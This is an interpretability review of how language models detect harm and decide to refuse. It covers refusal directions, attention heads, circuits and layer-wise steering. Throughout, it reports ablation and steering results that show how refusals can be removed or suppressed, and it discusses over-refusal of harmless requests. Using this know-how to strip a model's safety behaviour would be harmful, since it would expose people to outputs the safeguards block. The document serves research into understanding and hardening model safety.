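Two studies can also reach different conclusions about separation simply by measuring at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt's harm and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and least alike between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, without the same peak in the middle. Kompella and Mahajan also report nearly perpendicular harm and refusal directions in Sarvam-30B.

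The choice of prompts can exaggerate the separation. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) attributes part of a low cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions to harmless prompts with alarming words, which the model often refused. In such a set, most of the cases where harm and refusal disagree are harmless prompts that the model refused, so the resulting "refusal direction" may partly reflect a reaction to keywords.

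Grammar is another possible confound. A researcher could derive a refusal direction by comparing phrases such as "I can't help" with phrases such as "Here are the steps", which differ in grammatical form as well as in whether they agree to help. The resulting direction might separate commands from statements. If so, it would give "Explain how to pick a lock" and "Explain how to bake bread" similar scores and be a poor measure of danger. This problem affects the directions found by Arditi's and Zhao's groups less, because both groups compared harmful instructions with harmless ones. A stronger control would vary harmfulness and grammatical form independently.

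*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) provides some support for the distinction in conversations where a user pursues a harmful goal over several turns. Directions taken from the end of the user's instruction separated harmful from harmless content more consistently than directions taken from the template. Harmfulness directions also had fairly low cosine similarity to directions for whether the attempt succeeded. The paper concludes that harmfulness and refusal are "partially distinct", which seems about right for the geometry as a whole.

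### More than one way to refuse

So far "the refusal direction" has meant a single vector. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many vectors can play this role. Instead of averaging activations, they used optimisation to search for directions that increase refusal when added and reduce it when removed, with little effect on replies to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone is the set of vectors

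r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular vectors of length one. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Any direction in that quarter would affect refusal, including b₁ and b₂ themselves. The cones had up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions became less effective as dimensions were added.

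Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves its projection on r unchanged at that layer. But if a later feed-forward block adds some of r whenever the activation contains enough v, removing v also reduces r in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect between perpendicular refusal directions. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion for independence, under which removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several refusal directions met this criterion closely enough to have separate effects.

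Arguments that rely on cosine similarity can't show whether Zhao's harmfulness direction represents harm or is a second refusal direction. It is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, and adding it causes refusals, but both can also be true of a second refusal direction in the same cone. The reply inversion test can distinguish the two possibilities, because a second refusal direction should not have changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly".

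Optimisation finds cones of directions that can cause refusal, but the model may not use all of these directions when it refuses in practice. Wollschläger and colleagues did show that changes to a prompt can reduce activity along one of the independent directions, so real inputs can affect at least that one.

### What different refusals have in common

Changing the prompts also produces different refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 directions from different sets of prompts. These included prompts that models should decline, for reasons such as hate speech, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities, and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety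 refusals were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or limited abilities.

Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how they refused. Some replies expressed confusion, while others cited illegality or said the model wasn't human. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control knob.

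Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect. The steering strengths were chosen so that models refused at least 90 per cent of harmful prompts, which leaves little room for differences. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen-7B's refusal rate on harmful prompts at 50 per cent, the same as without steering.

In Gemma, ablating the direction for any single category stopped at most 14 per cent of refusals on a mixed set of prompts, whereas ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories stopped 81 per cent. A direction computed from a narrow set of prompts may therefore capture only part of what the model uses to refuse.

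Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation into a small number of more interpretable features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a style or topic. However, they selected features by comparing refused harmful prompts with accepted harmless ones, the same comparison that made Arditi's direction ambiguous. Unsurprisingly, some of the common features seem to represent harmful or illegal content.

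Refusals unrelated to harm avoid this ambiguity. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses matched sets of four prompts to compare safety refusals with refusals made because the model doesn't know the answer. The two kinds share a dominant direction. Since harm plays no part in declining an unanswerable question, this is better evidence for a distinct refusal signal than a direction derived only from harmful prompts. However, what the researchers learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse, so safety refusals may not be a simple combination of harm and a general refusal signal.

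Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This makes sense if the model represents fraud and violence differently but refuses both in much the same way. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction from one language in which a model has had safety training also works in others.

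Over-refusals fit this picture less well. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that one global direction captures refusals of harmful requests across tasks, but the directions for over-refusal vary by task. Activations for wrongly refused requests stay within the clusters for harmless versions of the same task. Yet in Zhao's experiment, the activations for such requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests by the end of the template. Both results could be right if most of the activation represents the task and a smaller part represents refusal. In that case, a single refusal direction may poorly describe over-refusals, which make up half of the mismatched prompts that Zhao's clustering depends on.

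### Readable harm in images

In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, a signal that can be read from the activations may also have little effect on refusal. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, studied the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes images for the language model. At layer 20 of the encoder, activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated clearly along a difference-of-averages direction. But steering at layers 18 to 20 left the refusal rate for unsafe inputs between 80 and 84 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without steering. Steering at layers 7 to 10 moved the rate to anywhere between 6 and 96 per cent.

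The strongest push in the later layers still raised refusals of safe inputs from 32 to 66 per cent. The large effects in the earlier layers are hard to interpret, because a moderate push raised refusals of unsafe inputs to 94 per cent, while a stronger push in the same direction cut them to 6 per cent. The stronger push may have distorted the activations instead of changing how harmful the input seemed.

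Karamat and colleagues tested steering in only one model and did not derive a separate refusal direction. Their experiment therefore can't show whether vision-language models represent harm and refusal separately.

### From position to depth

The separation in Zhao's experiments is mainly between token positions, so the clustering alone does not show that harm comes earlier in the network.

The transformer's design does impose some order, because attention at a given layer can read from earlier tokens only what previous layers have added there. If the template token gets its information about harm from the last word of the request, that information must already be present at the last word when the layer begins. But the template token can also attend to every other word of the request, so it could gather the evidence of harm directly from those words, and the signal at the last word might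 have no role in the refusal.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies separate sets of harm features and refusal features in Llama and Gemma models, and reports that suppressing harm features also suppresses refusal features downstream. This is some evidence that harm features help cause refusal features, but it does not show which attention heads or feed-forward blocks connect them.

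## Which parts of the model turn detection into refusal?

Zhou and colleagues proposed a middle stage in which a model associates harm with negative words, based on logit-lens readings at the end of the prompt. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers, the first few layers gave meaningless words. From about layer 16 to layer 24, harmless prompts gave positive emotional words and harmful prompts gave negative ones. Later layers replaced these with the opening of an answer or a refusal. In base models, the middle layers instead gave formatting words such as "answer" for both kinds of prompt, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the middle stage to safety training.

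They also measured how uniform the middle-layer words were. For each of N harmful prompts, they took the five top-ranked words at a layer. They then found the set T of five words that appeared most often across these lists, and computed

C = (1/5) Σ f(t)/N, summed over the words t in T

where f(t) is the number of prompts with t in their top five. If every prompt has the same five words, C is 1. Averaged over eight middle layers, it was 0.81 for Llama-2-13b-chat and 0.25 for Vicuna-7b, which answered more harmful requests. Across seven models, C had a correlation of −0.52 with the share of harmful requests that a model answered, and −0.81 when the requests were disguised.

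With only seven models, a correlation of −0.52 could easily be due to chance. The measure also depends partly on the behaviour it is meant to explain, because a model that refuses everything in the same way will tend to have the same words in its middle layers, whereas a model that answers some requests opens its responses in many different ways.

The emotional words could also be a by-product of the computation. The logit lens shows when a word appears, as with the late "sorry" in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, but not which components put it there.

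### A gate and its amplifiers

Frank looked for the link in individual attention heads. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads. He compared questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China with neutral questions of the same form, using 24 pairs to search for important heads and 120 pairs to check the main results. He describes the following sequence:

1. At layers 15 and 16, the signal for sensitive content forms.
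2. At layer 17, one head attends to the sensitive word and writes a vector into the residual stream. On the neutral questions, it attends to punctuation instead. Frank calls this head the gate.
3. At layers 22 and 23, several "amplifier" heads strengthen the push towards refusal. They attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to respond to a signal already in the stream and not to the sensitive word itself.
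4. Near the output, other heads contribute most of the direct push towards refusal words.

This account rests on four methods, which give different rankings of the same heads.

**Output attribution** measures what each head contributes directly to the output. Since the residual stream is a sum, the score of an output word is also a sum of contributions, apart from rescaling. If a head adds the vector x, its contribution to refusal is

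x · (r − a)

where r is the average unembedding vector of a set of refusal words and a is the unembedding vector of the first word of a normal answer. Frank took the difference in this quantity between the sensitive and the neutral question. A head in layer 35 came first. The gate came 149th with 24 pairs and 292nd with 120.

**Directional intervention** subtracts five times the projection of a head's activation onto the detection direction. This reverses that part of the signal, so the intervention is stronger than an ablation. Its effect is judged by how probable the neutral question's answer becomes as a reply to the sensitive question. An amplifier in layer 22 had the largest effect, closing 8.8 per cent of the gap between the two questions. The gate ranked sixth, closing 1.8 per cent.

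**Activation interchange** swaps one head's activation between the two questions. Let L(s) be the model's average surprise (negative log-probability per token) at the neutral answer after the sensitive question, and L(c) its surprise at the same answer after the neutral question. The gap is G = L(s) − L(c). Then

necessity = [L(s) − L(s, with the head's activation from c)] / G

sufficiency = [L(c, with the head's activation from s) − L(c)] / G

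Giving the gate its neutral activation during the sensitive question closed 1.13 per cent of the gap. The reverse swap raised the surprise after the neutral question by 0.34 per cent of the gap.

Frank scored ten heads by multiplying each one's necessity by its sufficiency, and the gate scored highest. In 10,000 runs with randomly flipped signs, none of the ten reached that score, so the effect is unlikely to be noise. But he tested only the heads that ranked highest in directional intervention, and a better candidate could exist among the other 1,142.

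**Knockout** sets the gate's output to zero, then repeats the output attribution for later heads. The contributions of five of the six tested heads fell, and the sixth head's rose. In a smaller check with 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened later contributions by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent for ten random heads at similar depths. The largest reduction from a random head was 7.7 per cent.

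The rankings differ because output attribution ignores what a head does through other heads. Suppose the residual stream contains two numbers, and only the first affects refusal words. An early head writes (0, 1). A later head writes (5, 0), but only if the second number is 1. Output attribution gives the early head a score of 0 and the later head a score of 5, but removing the early head also removes the later head's contribution. The same thing happens with the gate, but the effect is much weaker.

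### How much does the gate matter?

Frank ran all four methods on two other models and found a gate candidate near the middle of each:

| Model | Gate's layer | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 36 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 of 32 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In Phi and Gemma, the gate also came first in directional intervention. But one of the exceptions in Phi, a head in layer 16 that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier, contributed more to refusal after he removed the gate. If it mainly amplified the gate's signal, it should have contributed less. It may compensate for the missing gate, like the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe in other tasks.

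Nine more models, of up to 72 billion parameters, also had candidate heads, whose necessity ranged from 1.0 to 4.7 per cent. Frank did not run the knockout on these, so they may not have the same sequence of gate and amplifiers. He also compared smaller and larger versions of four models, and the strongest effect of any single head under directional intervention was always weaker in the larger version.

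These are all effects inside the model or on the probability of a fixed answer. To see whether the heads affect actual replies, Frank intervened on different groups of heads in Phi while it responded to safety prompts. People who did not know which heads he had changed labelled 33 replies for each condition:

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
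| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Changing the gate had no detectable effect on refusal, but changing ten heads across layers reduced refusals by a very large amount. No condition changed ten random heads across layers, so general damage to the model could explain some of the drop. It probably doesn't explain most of the drop, since changing 26 heads reduced refusals less than changing these ten did.

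The result did not hold for Gemma. Changing all the groups of heads that Frank identified in that model reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated count. Yet Gemma had the highest necessity in the first table, so a head's effect on the internal measure poorly predicts its effect on replies.

The evidence suggests that the "gate" is an intermediate head with some influence on several later heads, and that this influence shrinks when the question is written in a cipher. Frank describes the head as a trigger for later heads and says it does not control refusal alone. "Gate" implies that the head can let a signal through or block it, and even "trigger" may be too strong, because the model still refuses when the head is removed.

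### Groups of heads

Single heads may be too small a unit. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tested groups of heads in six chat models. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a bomb and one to make a model. "Detection heads" are those that attend more from the end of the prompt to the changed word when it is harmful. "Refusal heads" are those whose output during the reply points along a refusal direction, which they computed by comparing replies to the two kinds of prompt.

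They then swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts and measured the refusal heads' contribution to that direction. In five models, putting the harmless output into the harmful run closed 19.5 to 34.6 per cent of the gap between the prompts. The reverse swap closed 39.4 to 70.6 per cent. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were only 0.7 and 18.2 per cent. Because the swap was the only change, the detection heads must influence the refusal heads, at least in the five models.

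These percentages are not comparable to Frank's, which are far smaller. Chu and colleagues swapped many heads at once and measured the effect on other heads, while Frank swapped one head and measured the probability of an answer.

The two studies also assign heads that attend to a dangerous or sensitive word to different stages. Chu and colleagues treat this attention as detection, whereas Frank treats it as the start of routing, because a probe can already read the sensitive content one or two layers earlier. A head that copies information about "bomb" to the end of the prompt could fit either description. Since the pairs differ in a single word, detection heads may respond to dangerous vocabulary without detecting the user's intent.

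Some heads work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models lower the refusal signal on harmful prompts. Kompella and Mahajan report a late component in Sarvam-30B that writes the refusal and another that opposes it. Frank found two groups of heads in his models, one pushing towards refusal and one against it, and the activity of their leading heads had a correlation of −0.86 across prompts. The refusal signal at the output is therefore the net result of opposing contributions, and a head can change the reply by adding to the signal or by failing to cancel it.

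### The share of the feed-forward blocks

Most of the research is on attention heads, but feed-forward blocks also contribute. In Qwen3-8B, Frank finds that these blocks account for about 23 per cent of the direct push towards refusal across varied political questions, and about 61 per cent when the questions cover a single topic. When he swapped activations and measured the signal along the detection direction, the top feed-forward blocks had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. This difference is not surprising because a block is much larger than a head, but it means that a diagram of heads alone leaves out a large part of the computation.

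Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) give the feed-forward blocks an even larger role in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three base models to refuse, each with three methods: imitating good replies, imitating replies with written reasoning, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components contributed most to refusal.

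In Qwen3-8B, feed-forward blocks dominated under all three training methods. After preference training, for example, the most influential attention head had an effect of 0.19 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.48 for a feed-forward block one layer later. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant component depended on the training method. After plain imitation, it was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal (−0.33). After training with written reasoning, it was a feed-forward block in layer 31 that promoted refusal (+0.90).

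The Qwen result seems to conflict with Frank's gate in the same architecture. But Nguyen and colleagues examined components only in the five layers with the largest effects. These effects peaked late in the network, so they could easily have missed a head in the middle layers. They also studied models they had trained themselves, which may not refuse in the same way as the released chat model. Their Llama results suggest that different training can lead two copies of the same base model to use different components to refuse.

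### What counts as a circuit?

In interpretability research, a "circuit" is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour. When many components have small effects, the circuit's boundary depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce and on what happens to the rest of the model. The boundary would be obvious if there were only a few large effects.

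Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, make these choices explicit. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and split the problem in two at layer 15, where they had found a refusal direction. An "edge" in their analysis is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. They removed the refusal direction throughout the model, then restored the original activations on selected edges. They scored the result as

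faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_removed) / (m_normal − m_removed)

where m is the quantity that the circuit should reproduce. A score of 100 per cent means that the selected edges fully restore it.

Before layer 15, 699 of 260,956 edges restored 99 per cent of the signal along the refusal direction, but these edges only rebuild an internal signal. A circuit running from the start of the network to the model's preference for refusal words required 10,699 edges and had 86 per cent faithfulness. With only these edges intact, the model refused 91 per cent of 64 harmful prompts, compared with 98 per cent normally and 31 per cent with the refusal direction removed.

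A direct search from input to output, without the split at layer 15, needed 21,605 edges for similar faithfulness. Both searches had the same target in the same model, so the number of edges in "the refusal circuit" depends partly on the search method.

After Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated the 3,000 highest-scoring edges before layer 15, the model strongly preferred non-refusal words. Restoring only the projection on the refusal direction at that layer recovered 94 per cent of the lost preference for refusal. The contributions of many components can therefore combine along one direction, which would explain why a single direction can control refusal when no single head can.

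They ran the same kind of analysis on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A small set of edges again carried the effect of steering, but swapping the sycophancy direction alone accounted for only 30 per cent of the change that a sycophantic instruction produces. So the path that carries a researcher's added vector to the output may be quite different from the one that produces the behaviour in ordinary use.

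By this standard, Frank's gate belongs to a circuit for the internal contributions of some later heads. He has not shown that it belongs to a circuit for refusal, since removing it barely changes the model's replies. The evidence that the ten heads in Phi belong to a refusal circuit is stronger, although that experiment showed them to be important and not sufficient.

### Tracing a refusal through features

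Researchers at Anthropic studied interpretable features, similar to those that sparse autoencoders find, instead of heads. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will write an advertisement for either one alone, but mixing them produces toxic gas. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers built an attribution graph by working backwards from that word and estimating how much each feature had contributed to the next.

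In graphs for other harmful requests, features for particular dangers similarly activated more general "harmful request" features, which activated refusal features, which made "I" more likely. The features for particular dangers were active mostly on text like the pretraining data, while the general ones were active mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. Feature sets trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This suggests that the model learns many separate concepts of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general category and then to refusal. Zhou and colleagues gave pretraining and safety training similar roles, but in their account the intermediate step is emotional words rather than "harmful request" features.

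*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar order in open models, but its search started with features close to the refusal direction, so it may have missed other important features.

Attribution graphs can also fail to identify the cause of a refusal. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes from Anthropic, examined a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request about a bomb whose name the user had spelled out letter by letter. The graph gave almost no weight to the verb "make", so they predicted that the model would also refuse a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, with the name spelled the same way. It did, saying that it would not give advice about creating explosives.

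But when they traced the "harmful request" features back to find what activated them, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent the part of an activation that features fail to reproduce. A "bomb" feature seemed a possible cause, but it was more active on a normally spelled question about detecting bombs, which the model answered. They had used the graph to correctly predict an over-refusal, but could not use it to explain why the model refused.

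### Harm pressure in multiple-choice questions

Another gap in these graphs concerns attention. They show what a head copied from one position to another but take for granted where the head was attending. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. If the current position and an earlier one both consist of features, then, leaving aside scaling and the unexplained remainder, the product of query and key that sets a head's attention splits into pairs:

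score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i at the current position, and bⱼ is the activity of feature j at the earlier one. The head's query matrix maps feature i to the vector qᵢ, and its key matrix maps feature j to the vector kⱼ. A positive term increases attention to the earlier position, and a negative term reduces it.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied this to 129 questions with two answer choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question. They call this effect harm pressure.

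Normally, certain middle-layer heads pick out the answer. A feature for needing a multiple-choice answer, on the query side, interacts positively with a "correct answer" feature on the key side. The head therefore attends to the correct option and copies its letter forward. Goel and colleagues considered three ways in which harmful intent could disrupt this:

- The model might no longer represent the right answer as right. But the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93 per cent of cases.
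- A later layer might reverse the choice after the heads had made it. But the heads themselves often attended more to the wrong option.
- A refusal signal might interfere with the heads' attention. The evidence favoured this explanation.

The interference came from a feature named "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the attention heads, this feature on the query side interacted negatively with harm-detection features on the key side. In one head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature. It therefore seems to suppress attention to content marked as harmful, including the correct answer when it is marked that way.

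Steering against the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Applying the same steering only to the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the signal acts through attention.

The fall to 48.1 per cent looks more like two signals interfering than a consistent strategy of deliberately giving wrong answers. With two options, guessing would score 50 per cent, while a model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, that heads which select an answer compete with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B.

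Interventions on harm detection gave less consistent results. Weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may involve several features across many layers. Weakening one would then leave the others in place, while strengthening one could be enough to change the model's answer.

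The experiment also covers only part of the route from detection to response. The refusal feature is already active when it interferes with the heads, so the analysis explains how a refusal signal changes an answer but not how detected harm produces that signal. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results shared at a lab meeting.

The role of the "correct answer" feature can also be questioned. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, tested Llama 3 models with the options placed either before or after the question. If the options come first, their tokens cannot attend to the question, so nothing at those positions can mark one of them as correct, and the model must find the answer in some other way. The post covered only heads with large direct effects on the output, an approach that missed Frank's gate,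 and Claude may work differently. The objection also would not affect the steering result, which depends on the refusal feature.

The same refusal feature may be involved in other kinds of withholding. On the answer-selecting heads, it also interacted negatively with a feature for lists of medical symptoms, and Claude typically refers users to a doctor instead of diagnosing them. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly despite the statements of harmful intent. Goel and colleagues could not tell whether later training created the mechanism or extended one the base model already used for something else.

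## At what point is the refusal decided?

The heads that Frank linked to refusal in Qwen3-8B range from layer 17 to layer 35 of 36, so refusal could be decided at any point in the upper half of the network, or gradually across it. Kompella and Mahajan searched most thoroughly for where the decision happens, by steering Sarvam-30B at one layer after another.

The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. The researchers gave it 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless twin, in English and five Indian languages, and computed a harm direction for each language at every layer. At layer 11, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 between the directions for two Indian languages and 0.90 between those for English and an Indian language. A probe for the prompt's language was least accurate at the same layer, at 40 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent at layer 1 and 96 per cent at layer 18. Individual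 keywords can't easily explain a harm direction that is nearly the same in English and Tamil, although translated requests still share their topics.

### Commitment in the middle, writing at the end

To find what changes when the model refuses, Kompella and Mahajan subtracted the average activation for answered requests from the average for refused ones, at the point where the model gives its verdict. This difference has a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine with the harm direction is highest at layer 18, at about 0.095, which means only about 7.8 of the 81.7 units lie along the harm direction.

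The change that writes the refusal is largest in the last layer and nearly perpendicular to the signal for harm. Some of its growth is probably due to activations tending to get longer with depth. Kompella and Mahajan describe layer 18 as an outlier in this respect.

They then steered harmful requests that the model had answered, adding the harm direction at one layer for every token it generated:

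| Layer steered | Requests that became refusals |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

The individual figures are rough. Another run at layer 10 with the same strength gave 65 per cent instead of 80, with a confidence interval from 50 to 78. But the fall between layers 8 and 14 is too large to be noise.

Strengthening the harm signal at layer 10 or earlier makes the model refuse. By layer 14 it mostly doesn't, even though most of the change that writes the refusal happens in later layers. These results suggest that the model decides to refuse in the middle layers and writes the refusal in the last ones.

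Part of the decline may have another cause. Kompella and Mahajan used the same steering strength throughout, equal to about 27 per cent of the activation's usual length at layer 10. If activations are longer at layer 14, the same strength is a smaller share of their length and should have less effect, whether or not the refusal is already decided. Scaling the steering strength to the activation length at each layer would show how much of the decline remains.

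### Why steering once fades

The same harm direction had no lasting effect when they added it at layer 10 in a single pass. They used the logit lens to follow the log-probability of refusal words through the later layers:

| Layer | Without steering | With steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

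A difference of +1.70 makes refusal words about 5.5 times as likely. The effect is almost intact at layer 12, mostly gone by layer 14 and reversed by the output. None of the combinations of layers steered in a single pass made refusal words more likely in layers 15 to 18.

The last row also suggests that refusal words were never a realistic continuation at that point. A log-probability of −38 means a probability of practically zero, which is expected if the model was about to write more reasoning. Steering could have changed the reasoning without making "sorry" the next word, and this test would have missed that change.

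Steering at every generated token can work in two ways that steering in a single pass can't. First, it can change the text. If each token has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a sentence about possible harm, such a sentence has a 39 per cent chance of appearing within 100 tokens. If steering raises the chance per token to 2 per cent, the total rises to 87 per cent. Once the sentence is in the text, the model processes it from the first layer up, so information that entered at layer 10 can influence every layer. Second, layers above the steered one compute keys and values from the altered stream, and later tokens can attend to these.

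Kompella and Mahajan did not separate the effect of the steering from the effect of the words in the chain of thought. One could do so by removing the steering after the chain of thought and letting the model continue from the same text. If it still refused, the words alone would be enough to cause the refusal.

Their results also affect what "commits at layers 11 to 12" can mean. The steering sweep shows how deep into each forward pass the harm signal can still influence what the model writes next. It does not show that the first pass through layer 12 determines the whole reply.

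### What the last layer contributes

In Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks (experts), and each token uses only a few of them. Output attribution, which measures direct contributions to refusal words, showed that the experts in layers 14 to 16 contributed towards refusal. Near the output, large contributions partly cancelled: −3.0 from the experts at layer 17, +2.5 from the experts at layer 18 and −2.0 from attention at layer 18.

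Kompella and Mahajan also used a method that estimates a component's total effect, including its influence on later components:

effect ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ · ∂L/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ are the numbers the component outputs and L is the refusal logit. This gave +9.5 for the experts at layer 18, −8.9 for attention in the same layer, and values near zero everywhere else. The net push at layer 18 is therefore only about 0.6.

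The two methods give values for the last experts that differ almost fourfold, even though only a final rescaling and the unembedding come after those experts. This may be because the methods treat the rescaling differently. The signs of the values are therefore more reliable than their sizes. Halving the output of the attention that opposes refusal made the model refuse 54 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency, so this opposition does affect replies.

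Which experts track harm also depends more on language in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts at each layer whose use best tracked harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18, about as many as expected by chance. The model seems to detect harm in much the same way in every language but to write refusals with different components, which may help explain why it refuses less reliably in some languages.

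Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second mixture-of-experts model, also showed a late block writing the refusal and late attention counteracting it. But this is weak evidence of when the refusal was decided, because the last layers have to raise the probability of whatever word comes next. The same analysis of a compliant reply that starts with "Certainly" would probably also point to the last layers.

### Skipping a layer after harm is readable

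*SafeDepth* found that harm was readable at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, but changes at layers 20 and 21 could still reverse the reply. Most of these experiments used FlexiDepth, a version of the model in which a small added network chooses which of layers 17 to 32 to run for each token. On a benchmark of harmful requests, many of them disguised, FlexiDepth gave harmful replies to 41.7 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the complete model.

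Putting the skipped layers back at different times shows when they matter:

| Skipped layers put back | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| While the model processes the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While it generates the reply | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Throughout | 7.6% | 7.2% |

In Llama-3-8B, most of the safety benefit comes from processing the prompt, whereas in Sarvam-30B steering had to continue through generation. Llama-3-8B does not write out reasoning before it replies, so processing the prompt already includes writing the start of the refusal. Part of the benefit comes from the model refusing more requests in general, since it also handled harmless requests worse when the layers ran only for the prompt.

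The effect of restoring a single layer, again only for the prompt, varied greatly by layer. On one set of requests, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 cut harmful replies from 50 to 21.9 per cent. Restoring layer 23 cut them only to 46.9 per cent, and restoring layer 32 had no effect.

Reversals at single layers were rarer. Skipping a layer turned only six of 176 refusals, about 3 per cent, into harmful answers. In one case, skipping layer 21 led the model to write a fake report of a government disaster that it otherwise refused to write. A few requests may be so close to the boundary between refusing and answering that almost any disturbance can change the outcome.

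*SafeDepth* also includes one experiment that changes the signal and leaves all the layers in place. It took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and, only at layer 16, replaced the activation at its last token with the one from a matching harmful request. The model first said it could not provide tutorials, then outlined how developers could repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same length did not have this effect. This is only one example, but it suggests that refusal was not yet decided at layer 16 and that the harm signal could influence it separately from the topic.

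The conflict with the Sarvam result is smaller when the layers are compared by relative depth. Layer 12 of Sarvam-30B is the thirteenth of 19, about 68 per cent of the way up, and layer 20 of Llama-3-8B is at about 63 per cent. In both models, interventions still had large effects around three-fifths of the way through.

Reblitz-Richardson's layer-by-layer swaps suggest that refusal is decided earlier in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Removing harmful content had a consistent effect on the refusal signal below layer 15 but not at layer 16. If Llama-3-8B behaves the same way, then in some of the reversals at layers 20 and 21, the model would have failed to write a refusal that was already decided. In OLMo-3-7B, another open chat model, removing harmful content still had a consistent effect at the layer where he measured the refusal signal.

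That difference between models shrank when the researcher compared both at layer 12. A model can therefore appear to commit in an unusual way only because he tested it at too late a layer.

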